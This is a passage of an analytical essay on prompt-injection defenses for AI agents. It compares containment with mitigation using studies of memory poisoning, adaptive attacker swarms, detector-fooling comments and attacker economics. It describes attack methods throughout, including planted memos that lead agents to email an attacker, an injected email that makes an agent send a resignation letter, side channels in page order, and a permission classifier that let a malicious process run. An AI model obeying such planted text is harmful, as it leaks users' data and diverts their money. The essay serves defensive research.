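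Chrome adds an "alignment critic", another model that receives a description of each proposed action and blocks any that don't serve the user's goal. Other checks are ordinary code, including one that restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because a newly invented address could contain private data. This still leaves a side channel, since the order in which the agent opens permitted pages can carry information.

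| Control | What decides | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tools limited by role | Code | Misuse of a permitted tool |
| Network allow-list | Code | A leak through a permitted site |
| Chrome's check on addresses | Code | Signals in the choice of pages |
| Chrome's limit on sites | A model chooses the sites, and the browser can enforce the choice | Approval of a harmful site |
| Chrome's alignment critic | A model | Approval of a harmful action |
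| Confirmation before opening a banking or medical site | Code asks, using a fixed list, and the user answers | Careless approval |
| Confirmation before a purchase or message | The agent has to pause, and the user answers | A missed pause or careless approval |

How well each kind of confirmation protects the user depends on what triggers it. A hijacked agent can't open a listed banking site without the user's confirmation, but Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase on an ordinary shop's site.

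Some products now let a model approve actions in place of the user. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to decide which commands may run, and Willison reports that in 2026 Anthropic made it the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In August he described a case in which the classifier allowed a malicious process to start. Claude noticed the compromise, but the classifier blocked the command to stop the process. This wasn't strictly prompt injection, since Claude hadn't followed a planted instruction. Willison endorsed advice to run unattended agents in a container or virtual machine, restrict their network access and keep credentials away from them, all limits that hold even when the classifier is wrong.

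### Scoped tools in a team of six agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) compared a limit enforced by code with measures that try to stop the injection. They built a system of six agents that analyze financial documents, attacked it in 14 ways with 50 prepared texts for each, and then added four defenses one at a time. The limit enforced by code was a gateway that gave each agent only the tools for its role. For example, the agent that retrieves documents couldn't run code.

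| Defense | Direct injection | Through tool results | Between agents | Through the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security rules in prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Screening at each agent's boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual messages | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |

Limiting tools stopped every attempt in the tests to use a tool outside an agent's role, but injections kept succeeding in other ways, so by these figures it looks like one of the weaker defenses. In Paul and Nandy's opening example, a planted instruction makes the compliance agent approve all requests. Limiting that agent's tools wouldn't prevent this, because approving requests is its job.

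The other three defenses only lowered the rates. The fall to 2.8% with signed messages is surprisingly large, because a signature proves which agent sent a message, and an agent influenced by planted text can still sign its output. Paul and Nandy put the success rate with all four defenses at 4.2%, but their figures for the four categories average 3.2% when weighted the same way as their baseline. The study is also small, covering one system, a fixed set of attack texts and three models from 2024. It reports the highest rate among the three models.

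The result for scoped tools depends less on these numbers because it follows from the design. The rule is that no agent calls a tool outside its role. The gateway checks every call, so the rule fails only if there is an error in the gateway or in the list of roles. This meets the conditions for class elimination, so containment can eliminate a class of consequence even when the injection succeeds. It does so only on the channels that the enforcing code covers. For example, if the retrieval agent could ask the code agent to run something on its behalf, the gateway would allow the call because it is within the code agent's role.

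### Instructions that wait in memory

Long-term memory is an easily overlooked channel. The Rule of Two applies to a single session with a fresh context window, but an assistant with memory can store a planted instruction on Monday and follow it in a Friday session that reads no untrusted mail.

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested this with simulated office tools and nine open models. In the first session, the user asked the agent to find compliance rules in a document store and save them to memory. A fake memo in the store required copies of all outgoing email to go to an outside auditor, whose address belonged to the attacker. After two unrelated sessions, the user started a fourth and asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project update. An attack succeeded if the agent sent email to the attacker. Each model ran 40 times under each defense.

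| Defense | Where it acts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 88.6% |
| Two filters on the user's request | Before the agent retrieves the memo | 88.9% each |
| Two filters on retrieved documents | Before the model reads the memo | 88.9% each |
| Security rules in the system prompt | While the model decides what to do | 77.8% |
| Memory sandbox | Between memory and action | 11.1% |

The memory sandbox removes the tool that reads stored values. With it in place, eight of the nine models never sent anything to the attacker. The ninth accounts for the entire 11.1% attack success rate, but its result didn't recur when Leong restarted the test software. He had chosen models on which the attack worked in earlier screening. In almost every set of 40 runs, all the runs had the same outcome, so the evidence amounts to about nine observations per defense.

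The filters on the user's request failed because the memo came from the document store and never passed through them, so a better classifier in the same place would have failed too. The filters on retrieved documents received the memo, but the small models behind them classified it as harmless. Three stronger models later each flagged the same memo in all 50 trials, with no false alarms on ten harmless documents, so that failure came from the small models. The sandbox didn't need to recognize the memo, because it cut the connection between the stored instruction and the email tool.

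It cut only one connection, however. Three other models, running on a cloud service, found the memo again in the document store and sent mail to the attacker in 39, 22 and 13 of 40 runs. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, Leong removed both the recall tool and the document search from the last session, and the attack succeeded in none of 905 runs. He did those runs before fixing a bug in the test's memory tool, but the result is easy to explain because neither tool was there to bring the memo back.

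With the sandbox on, the agent could list the names of stored facts but not read them, which defeats much of the purpose of a memory. Leong found no loss on an email task that needed no recall, but didn't test tasks that need it. Leaving the memory in place is risky even if a model seems not to act on it. GPT-5.4 stored the attacker's rule and sent nothing in 40 runs when the user asked only for a draft. But when the user supplied the content and asked it to send the email, it included the attacker in all 20 runs.

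*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses against an attacker that revised its emails for each one. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro with no defense, between 80% and 100% of attacks succeeded after 100 harmless sessions, depending on the type of memory. Cutting each stored entry to 80 characters left the rate at 85% for a memory kept as a simple list, because the attacker could write shorter instructions. A stricter policy labels whole sessions, much as FIDES labels values. A session becomes tainted once it reads the inbox or retrieves a memory that a tainted session saved, and it then can't send email.

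No attack succeeded under this policy, and Das and colleagues prove that none can as long as the labels are complete. The proof doesn't cover an agent that copies tainted text into an unmarked memory. With one common type of memory, the assistant's average success across seven kinds of ordinary task fell from 99% to 71%. Success fell most on tasks that combined using the inbox with sending mail. The policy blocks a reply even when the user asks the assistant to find an email and dictates the reply herself.

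## How to measure whether a defense raises cost or removes a class

Das and colleagues backed their 0% attack success rate with a proof, but most reports of 0% come without one. On its own, a score of zero can mean that the defense makes the attack impossible, that the attacker was weak, or that the agent would have ignored the attack even without the defense.

### What a score of zero can mean

Testing the same defense against different attackers shows how much a weak attacker can understate its vulnerability. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this comparison in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). They built 100 scenarios in which an agent does an ordinary task, such as booking a tutoring session, and the last tool it uses returns text meant to make it call an unrelated tool, such as one that records blood pressure. The target was Google's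 Gemini 4 Argon with its external safeguards off. In the main comparison, three weaker Gemini models each had up to 150 attempts per scenario and failed every time, so a test using only those models would have reported a 0% success rate. When Gemini 4 Argon wrote the attacks itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within 320.

Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals because a model that is vulnerable to injection may still refuse an action because it is harmful. The 34% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often an attacker could steal money, but it shows that planted text can direct the model.

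*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, a defense that checks each tool call against a set of permissions, using a small open model and part of AgentDojo. In the office environment, no attack succeeded with or without Progent, so readers would have wrongly credited Progent if they had seen only the defended run. When the user asked how many appointments she had on a certain day, the agent read a planted command in a calendar entry, ignored it and answered the question.

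If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3/*n*. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one attempt, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. But this bound applies only to further attempts of the same kind. Willison (2026) wrote that another set of 6,000 failed attempts gives no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

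A defense can eliminate a class of attack and still have an attack success score above zero. If CaMeL repeats a false phone number from the plumber's email, the attacker has succeeded, but CaMeL's rule against unrequested tool calls still holds. Testers therefore have to report attack success separately for each class that a defense is claimed to eliminate.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

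A mitigation leaves the attacker some chance on each attempt, so the protection it gives depends on how many attempts the attacker can afford. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success in *k* = 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after 299. A mitigation that cuts *p* to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to 9.5%, but over 1,000 attempts it is 63% again.

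If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker who keeps trying until one works needs 1/*p* attempts on average. If each attempt costs *c*, the expected cost of a success is *c*/*p*. At two cents an attempt, that is $2 when *p* is 1% and $20 when it is 0.1%. An attacker who doesn't care which target is compromised can instead try once on each of *N* targets and expect *Np* successes. With *p* at 0.1%, sending one email to each of 100,000 assistants yields about 100 successes.

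Two papers on jailbreaks include the attacker's effort in their measures. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per case, including failed cases, by the success rate, then divides the result by the same figure for the undefended model. If a success takes 10 queries without the defense and 200 with it, the index is 20. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score in which a success counts for less the more steps it took, and a failure counts as zero. Both measures are more informative than the success rate alone for comparing mitigations, but neither can show that a defense has eliminated a class. With no successes, the *TRACE* formula divides by zero, and the other score is zero whether the attack was impossible or the budget was too small.

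### Where independence fails

Measured success rates usually rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula implies. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% after ten and 99% after 100. VentureBeat reported a 78.6% success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts in computer use. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, so the formula gives practically 100% for 200 attempts.

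Differences between targets could explain this, as with NIST's five attacker goals. Suppose that attempts succeed 2% of the time on half the targets and never on the other half. The average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts per target break only 43% of the targets, compared with 63% if every target had a 1% rate, and no number of attempts breaks more than half. A system that guarantees the security of some actions and only mitigates attacks on others would produce this kind of curve, so an average can hide a real guarantee as well as a weakness. The cost *c*/*p* is also misleading here, because half the targets can't be broken however much the attacker spends.

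An attacker can use what it learns from early targets to make later ones easier to attack. Kurakin and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon attack the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting with no stored strategies. Argon broke 65% of the scenarios when it began each one afresh, and 95% when it could record what had worked and reuse it.

Assistants that run on the same model also tend to share weaknesses. The average number of successes is still *Np*, but the actual number varies more. If 100,000 assistants respond independently and *p* is 0.1%, the attacker will nearly always get between 70 and 130 successes. If they all respond alike, a given email has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling all of them and otherwise fools none. A bank whose customers all use one assistant should plan for the large loss as well as the average one.

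### Success as a function of effort

Plotting attack success against the attacker's effort is more informative than measuring it at a single level of effort. Under a mitigation, success rises with effort. For example, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 66% of scenarios at 150 attempts and 90% at 320. Under class elimination, attacks in the stated class should never succeed, regardless of effort, until someone finds a flaw in the enforcing component. An attack that exploits the flaw may then work every time until engineers fix it.

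A flat curve does not prove that a defense has eliminated a class. *CoER* (2026) describes a defense that trains a small open model against an evolving attacker. When the researchers continued to train only the attacker, its success rate rose from 0.36% to at most 0.59%. Training does not make a successful attack impossible, so the curve may reflect the limits of that attacker. Gemini 4 Argon also looked unbreakable until it was tested against a stronger attacker.

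Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, offer a good design for measuring how much a defense raises attacker cost. They studied language models that search source code for bugs. The attacker submits code containing a real bug, with a comment falsely claiming that the code is safe, and succeeds if a detector that had found the bug now misses it. For each defense, they first replayed comments written for the undefended detector to measure the immediate effect, then let the attacker revise the comments for up to five rounds. One defense was a prompt telling the detector not to trust comments. Another had the detector analyze the code without comments in a separate step before seeing the full version.

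| Detector | Warning in the prompt: at once | After five rounds | Separate analysis: at once | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | 67.0% | 93.9% | 18.3% | 49.6% |
| VulnLLM-R | 70.8% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Vul-RAG | 17.1% | 42.3% | 35.1% | 49.5% |
| VulTrial | 86.7% | 99.0% | 60.0% | 96.2% |

Without a defense, attacks succeeded 91% to 100% of the time after five rounds. Stopping at the first measurement would have made the separate analysis look much more effective on OpenVul and VulTrial than it was. The zero for VulnLLM-R is impressive, but that detector still reads the comments in its second step, so the design doesn't rule out a comment that changes its verdict.

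Wu and Nita-Rotaru most strongly recommend another defense, a model that deletes unverifiable comments before the detector runs. Fewer than 3% of attacks got past it. However, they tested it only with the strongest comments from the earlier runs and did not let the attacker revise them against the filter, so this figure belongs with the immediate results.

### Weeks of expert attack

Automated attackers are convenient but may miss what a skilled person would find. In 2020 Dullien, who blogs as halvarflake, published rules for anyone about to ship a mitigation. Every mitigation adds complexity, reduces usability or slows the system, and in his experience developers often justify these drawbacks with claims that outsiders can't check, such as "it makes attacks harder".

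Dullien's rules require a design document with a definite claim. Ideally, the document names certain past bugs and claims that the mitigation makes it impossible to reliably exploit bugs like them. If the developers can claim only that exploitation becomes harder, they should give a number, for instance that writing an exploit takes more than *N* months. They then choose a few historical bugs and give an experienced exploit developer four to eight full working weeks to get past the mitigation. Dullien says that the mitigation usually turns out to be weaker than claimed, which he considers good news because it spares everyone the burden of adopting it. He also wants the mitigation's own code reviewed very strictly, particularly in an operating system's kernel.

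For the invoice assistant, such a claim might be that an expert who knows the design and can practice on a copy needs more than four weeks to redirect one payment in a hundred. Published injections would replace historical bugs. The claim would also have to specify the attacker's model and computing budget, and it would go out of date as models improved. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attackers who are better at exploiting software bugs are also better at writing injections. Of the five attackers they compared, Gemini 4 Argon was the best at both, but the other four performed almost equally to one another, so the evidence for the link comes mostly from one model.

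If a defense is claimed to take an expert eight weeks to bypass, a bypass in the first week refutes the claim. If the expert fails, the result only sets a lower limit on the time people of similar skill would need. *Mitigations*, an account of a 2017 panel discussion that included Dullien, describes the same difficulty in measuring control-flow integrity. The panelists agreed that it makes exploitation harder, but said the increase in difficulty is hard to quantify and depends on the program.

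### When a convenient number replaces the aim

Weeks of expert work are expensive, so developers often count something easier. In 2024, the operating system OpenBSD adopted a compiler option that erases return addresses left on the stack after a function finishes. Attackers can use these leftovers to find the code addresses they need for return-oriented programming. In *Is Cleaning Costly?*, Callahan and Shaikh (2026) ported the option to FreeBSD and counted the pointers into the standard C library on a test program's stack.

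The option worked as its designers intended, reducing the number of such return addresses from 20 to 2. But the stack held many other pointers into the library, so the total fell only from 110 to 92 (16%), and attackers often need just one pointer. The option enlarged the affected code by about 8%. It slowed three realistic workloads by between 0.3% and 2%, and the worst artificial one by 27%.

Callahan and Shaikh describe this as local success without global success. They borrow the term "surrogation" from management accounting for mistaking a measure for the goal it represents. But their own study also counts pointers, in a single artificial program, and they did not attempt an exploit. They acknowledge that OpenBSD links its library in a random order at each boot, which might make the remaining pointers less useful. A trial of the kind Dullien recommends would be better evidence either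 way.

Injection detectors have the same problem. Narisetty and colleagues cite Attention Tracker, a detector that separated attacks from ordinary text perfectly on standard benchmarks. On another test it missed 69% of the attacks, and it missed all of them after attackers changed only the separator between the legitimate text and the injection.

### What a bypass refutes, and how engineers repair it

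A defense eliminates a vulnerability class only if no attack in that class can succeed, so a single counterexample refutes the claim. For CaMeL, that would be one run in which untrusted text added a tool call to the plan. A filter can make injection harder even if some attacks still succeed, so testing that claim requires measuring how much harder injection becomes.

The repair that follows a bypass also helps show whether the defense removed a vulnerability class. Multi-CaMeL closed the gap between agents without changing CaMeL's rule, and the fix for CrabbyAVIF corrected one library without changing Rust's rules. Code reuse, by contrast, bypassed non-executable memory even though that defense contained no error, so defenders had to add address randomization.

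Retraining can greatly reduce the attack success rate without changing the kind of protection. In one of Anthropic's injection tests without safeguards, the rate fell from 31.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 to 3.70% against Claude Opus 5, but this took a new model, and some attacks still succeed. The size of a patch is a poor guide to the kind of protection it provides, since adding one phrase to a filter is a tiny change. A better test is whether the repaired system again stops every attack in the class or only the reported one.

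### Trusted components, exceptions and lost tasks

A guarantee is more credible when less has to be correct for it to hold. Narisetty and colleagues cite a 1972 US Air Force study that set three requirements for a component that checks access: it must run on every access, attackers must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify. For an agent, this component includes the policies and whatever decides which text came from whom. Narisetty and colleagues found that every system they surveyed under-specified how to decide where text came from.

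A language model among a defense's trusted components is a warning sign, because nobody can verify it. Progent checks permissions with ordinary code, but a model writes those permissions and can widen them after reading tool results. Narisetty and colleagues aimed an adaptive attack at this model by presenting the malicious action as a routine, authorized step. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent. With it, the standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adaptive attack 2.6%. The adaptive attack is a weak test because it did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues think its milder wording probably persuaded the agent less often, and say the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense.

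Testers should count exceptions too, including approvals, tools without a policy and policies that someone relaxed to get work done. Suppose CaMeL asks the user about every account number taken from an email, and users approve 30% of the fraudulent ones without checking. An attacker who alters the number then succeeds 30% of the time, even though CaMeL's interpreter works correctly. Narisetty and colleagues therefore propose reporting how often a defense asks for approval.

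Comparing useful work at equal security prevents an agent that does nothing from scoring best, though it doesn't separate mitigation from elimination. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% on average. In the office environment, the share fell from 56.3% to 28.5%, even though no attack had succeeded there without Progent. For CaMeL, Narisetty and colleagues cite a completion rate of 77% on AgentDojo, against 84% for an undefended agent. The 77% is far above the 30% in SecureClaw's test, so the loss depends heavily on the model and on how well someone adapts the system.

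### A graph of the invoice attack

The graph that Jacobs and colleagues used to find fragile memory defenses can be used to test a defense on paper. Each node is a capability, something the attacker can do or knows, and each edge is an action that leads to a new capability. Some actions need two capabilities at once. For instance, to redirect a function pointer, an attacker may need to be able to write to memory and to know where the program's code is.

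A defense removes edges from the attack graph, where each edge is a step that gives an attacker a new capability. Safe Rust removes the four that produce pointers outside an object, to freed memory, to memory of the wrong type, or to uninitialized memory. A program can check a defense by starting with the capabilities every attacker has and repeatedly adding those that the remaining edges make available, until nothing new appears. If the resulting set includes one of the attacker's goals, the defense has a gap in its design.

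The method also tests combinations of defenses. Jacobs and colleagues found 55 minimal sets of defenses that blocked every attacker goal in a C program. When they connected the program to a component written in safe Rust, only four of those sets still worked. Those four prevent invalid pointers from arising, whereas many of the others only check pointers when they are used, and the Rust component doesn't make those checks.

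A small graph of the invoice example needs eight edges.

| Edge | What the attacker has | Action | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An email in the inbox | The assistant opens it | Text that a model reads |
| 2 | Text that a model reads | The planning model obeys it | Control of the planner |
| 3 | Text that a model reads | A model copies a false account number from it | Choice of the payee |
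| 4 | Control of the planner | The planner writes in the attacker's account number | Choice of the payee |
| 5 | Choice of the payee | The payments tool pays | The money (goal) |
| 6 | Control of the planner | The planner fetches the bank statements | Statements in the planner's context |
| 7 | Control of the planner, and statements in its context | The planner emails them out | The statements (goal) |
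| 8 | Control of the planner, and statements in its context | The planner opens a web address that contains them | The statements (goal) |

Without a defense, edges 1, 3 and 5 lead to the money, and edges 1, 2, 6 and 7 lead to the statements. Cutting edges then gives these results:

| Defense | Edges cut | Money | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | None, but edge 1 becomes less likely | Reachable | Reachable |
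| Trained model | None, but edge 2 becomes less likely | Reachable | Reachable |
| CaMeL without data policies | 2 | Reachable through 1, 3 and 5 | Not reachable |
| CaMeL paying approved payees only | 2 and 5 | Not reachable | Not reachable |
| Network allow-list that permits the mail service | 8 | Reachable | Reachable through 7 |

The graph shows that an attacker can steal the statements by email despite the allow-list, and that training the model to ignore instructions does nothing about edge 3, where the email contains only a false number.

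Multiplying the probabilities on the edges can underestimate how often an adaptive attacker succeeds. If a classifier misses 10% of planted emails and the model follows the instructions in 5% of those it reads, the product is 0.5%. The true figure can be much higher because the attacker looks for wording that defeats both.

A missing edge can also make a target look unreachable when it isn't. Jacobs and colleagues concede that no such model can be complete. For example, boundary laundering between agents adds a route to controlling the planner that bypasses the cut at edge 2. If the payment policy is to ask the user instead of refusing, her approval is another edge to the money.

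### Four defenses compared

The table below applies the tests to four defenses. E marks an entry based on a measurement or a recorded case, and J marks a judgment based on the defense's design. The entries on the effort needed to get past the classifier and the trained model use *PIArena* (2026), which counted the rounds of revision an automated attack needed per question on a question-answering test. Each attack took about eight seconds on average.

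| Test | Classifier | Trained model | CaMeL | Network allow-list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success as effort grows | Rises to between 71% and over 90% (E) | Rises from 13% to 34% for Gemini 4 Argon (E) | Stays at zero for unrequested calls (J) | Stays at zero for direct connections to unlisted sites (J) |
| Effort to bypass | 1.04 rounds for PromptGuard (E) | 4.56 rounds for SecAlign++ (E) | Unknown | Unknown |
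| One counterexample refutes the claim | No (J) | No (J) | Yes (J) | Yes (J) |
| Repair after a bypass | Retraining, with new wordings still possible (J) | New training, which lowers the rate (E) | Local, as with messages between agents (E) | Correct the list or the check (J) |
| Trusted components | The classifier and the agent's model (J) | The whole model (J) | Interpreter, policies, source records and tool descriptions (J) | The network check and the list (J) |
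| Exceptions | Nobody can list them (J) | Nobody can list them (J) | Approvals and relaxed policies (J) | Every site on the list (J) |
| Useful tasks completed | Depends on false alarms (J) | Little loss (J) | 30% to 77% on AgentDojo (E) | Loses tasks that need other sites (J) |

The evidence is strongest where defenses failed, because researchers can record a bypass. The zeros for CaMeL and the allow-list follow from their designs, provided the enforcing code is correct. The closest evidence for the allow-list is the zero that Deep and colleagues measured for their output filter, but their scoring missed encoded secrets.

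Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested defenses outside the model mostly on fixed benchmarks. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defenses that had looked strong when tested this way. Narisetty and colleagues propose tests in which attackers who know the policy try forged sources, misleading approval requests and side channels. They also single out an attack that uses only actions the policy allows. Such an attack could succeed without violating the policy, so it would measure how much harm the policy still permits.

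## When raising attacker cost is enough

People can agree on how often a defense fails and still disagree about whether it is good enough. Suppose tests show that the invoice assistant pays the wrong account in one attack out of 100. Some security researchers would refuse to release it, but companies that build agents mostly try to lower that rate and manage the remaining risk.

### The 99% argument

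Willison (2025) disagrees with people who defend 99% effective mitigations by saying that no security fix is certain to work. His counterexample is the parameterized query, which stops every SQL injection when programmers use it correctly. If a programmer forgets to use one and someone reports the mistake, fixing that query restores complete protection. He writes that if the measures against SQL injection were only 99% effective, nothing people do with relational databases would be safe.

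The argument assumes that some security fixes are complete, that a 1% failure rate is ruinous, and that it is reasonable to ask for a complete fix for agents too.

Correcting one forgotten parameterized query closes that hole for every possible input, while retraining a model after a successful injection gives no such assurance. The usual objection to complete fixes, that all software has bugs, doesn't remove this difference, and Willison doesn't claim that programmers never make mistakes.

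Whether a 1% failure rate is ruinous depends on how often attackers can try and what they gain. An attacker can send a website thousands of requests in a few minutes, and a single success may expose every customer's records. Emails to the invoice assistant also cost little to send, but each success yields only one user's payment. Someone who receives one such email a year runs a 1% annual risk of losing $400, which is unpleasant but bearable. A company that receives hundreds, each aimed at its payroll, will almost certainly lose money to at least one of them.

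The 99% figure is also ambiguous. It could mean that every attempt has a 1% chance of success, or that 99 out of 100 attack texts never work and the other always does. In the second case, the attacker discards the 99 and reuses the one that works, so later victims have no protection.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 0.5% of the time. But when the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Most of the effort goes into finding an attack, so a success rate measured during the search can badly understate the risk to the next victim. The reruns used identical scenarios, so the attacks would probably work less often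 in a stranger's inbox.

CaMeL provides an equivalent of the parameterized query for part of an agent's work. Its program fixes the tool calls before the email arrives, much as a parameterized query fixes the command before the user's text arrives. Engineers can repair an error in the interpreter without changing the rule. CaMeL also has a similar gap. Without a payment policy, it will pay whatever account number it receives, just as a parameterized query will look up whatever customer number it receives.

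The comparison with databases fails when an agent has to decide what to do based on the meaning of a text, which a database never does. Agents that repair software from error messages or score CVs have to do this, and nobody has a complete defense for them. Willison's argument is a good reason to reject a 99% defense when a complete one exists, but when none exists, it can only be a reason not to give the agent the task.

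### The laboratories' position

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concerns an agent that clicks and types in the user's own browser. OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees challenging, so the company aims to keep raising the cost of exploitation. It used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model that tests each draft attack in a simulator and revises it using the target's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one resulting attack, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, and a malicious email in her inbox caused the agent to send her chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI trained the agent against such attacks and released the new version to all users.

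Google takes much the same view. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem one solves and moves on from. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google designed its layers of defense to make attacks harder, more expensive and more complex. Some layers are models that Google retrains on new attacks and their variants. Others, which Gavish calls deterministic, include user confirmation, checks on web addresses and rules about which tools may follow one another. Engineers can change these quickly through a central policy engine. A deterministic defense can still be incomplete. One of Gavish's examples is blocking a known attack by its text pattern, which stops that text every time but can miss a rewording.

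The case for raising costs is that most attackers want money, so a defense only has to make attacks unprofitable. Combining defenses also helps. In *Failure got cheap*, Vauda models an attack as a chain of steps whose probabilities of success multiply, so each added layer reduces the risk further unless one wording can defeat several layers. Vauda also points out that if any step has zero probability of success, the attack fails however many times it is tried, which is a good reason to include at least one enforced rule among the layers.

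In late 2025, Anthropic reported that layered safeguards cut an adaptive attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in browser tests from 8.0% to 1.4%. Anthropic still wrote that a 1% rate "represents meaningful risk".

General agents are also useful now, and designs that fix the plan in advance still can't complete many tasks, because a browser agent has to respond to pages that nobody foresaw. Vendors have a commercial interest in this argument, but the limitation is real. OpenAI advises users to partly withhold capabilities by keeping the agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't need an account, and by avoiding requests as broad as "take whatever action is needed."

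OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams, which nobody has eliminated either. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. The Decoder calls the comparison misleading. One important difference is that a con artist has to persuade each person separately, while millions of users may share one model, and wording that fools one copy will often fool others. But the vendor can also update every copy at once, which is impossible with people.

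### What an attack has to earn

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) use a simple model in which an attack's value to a criminal is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit. The model explains why criminals concentrate on popular software, since a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper. They estimate that an attack with even a $1,000 up-front cost needs several thousand potential victims to be profitable.

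Language models lower an attacker's costs. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. For $270, it reported vulnerabilities in 54 of them. Nineteen of the reports were correct, including three of high severity. That is $90 per serious flaw, not counting the time the researchers spent checking the reports. In May 2025 they still considered such attacks too expensive, but models have since become much better at finding and exploiting bugs.

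For prompt injection, it helps to separate the cost of developing an attack, *F*, from the cost of each attempt, *c*. If an attacker emails *N* assistants once each, and each email succeeds with probability *p* and then earns *V*, the expected profit is

*N*(*pV* − *c*) − *F*.

Suppose 3,000 small firms use an accounting package with an invoice assistant. One planted email in 1,000 succeeds and diverts $400, and each email costs two cents to send. An attacker who sends one email to each firm expects to gain 38 cents per firm, or $1,140 in all, before development costs.

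| Who develops the attack | Development cost | Expected profit | Firms needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist working for about two weeks | $5,000 | −$3,860 | About 13,200 |
| An AI model | $300 | +$840 | About 790 |

The assistant is equally resistant in both rows, but cheaper development has made the attack profitable. To make it unprofitable again, the vendor would have to cut the success rate from 0.1% to below 0.03%. Limiting payments to unfamiliar accounts to less than $120 per firm would have the same effect, so the defense can combine a mitigation with a containment measure. With a $20 limit, the emails would earn no more than they cost, so the attack would be unprofitable no matter how many firms used the package.

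### Costs paid once and costs paid every time

Dividing the cost this way also clarifies an argument in the conference keynote *Repeated vs. single-round games in security* (Dullien, 2017). Dullien complains that defenders ask what it costs to find a bug or break into an organization, as if the attacker did it only once. He would ask what the next bug costs an attacker who has already found *n*. Learning a modern browser's code takes one to four months, but after that the bugs aren't scarce. Getting past address randomization often follows the same pattern.

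Dullien also suspects that high entry costs mainly drive out hobbyists, so that fewer bugs get found and fixed and more are left for professional attackers. His cost curves are illustrations rather than measurements, but he knows of no perpetually buggy software that anyone has "mitigated into security".

A one-time cost adds to *F*, and the attacker can spread it over all the victims. The $5,000 attack loses money against 3,000 firms but would earn $109,000 against an assistant with 300,000 users. A recurring cost adds to *c*, and if each attempt cost more than 40 cents, the attack would lose money at any scale. Recurring costs therefore matter most for popular assistants.

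Attackers can spread the effort of developing one attack across many targets. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, one participant wrote a template that presents the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel. With small changes, it succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 also succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models.

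For most models, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so each new success took about as many attempts as the last. This seems to contradict Dullien, but the researchers removed duplicate texts aimed at the same model and scenario. That means resending a working attack to new victims, as a criminal would, didn't count.

On the web, an attacker doesn't even have to send each agent a message. *AgentCanary* (2026) observes that the attacker needs to poison a shared page or document only once, and later agents trigger the instruction each time they read it.

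| Defense | Cost the attacker pays once | Cost for each further victim |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model or injection classifier | Finding a wording that works | Almost none until the vendor updates it |
| Secret key for each session | Finding a wording that doesn't depend on the key | Almost none |
| User's approval | A convincing pretext | Deceiving another person |
| Mail from approved senders only | Little | Hijacking a mailbox that the victim trusts |
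| Payments to approved payees only | Little | Gaining control of an account on the victim's list |

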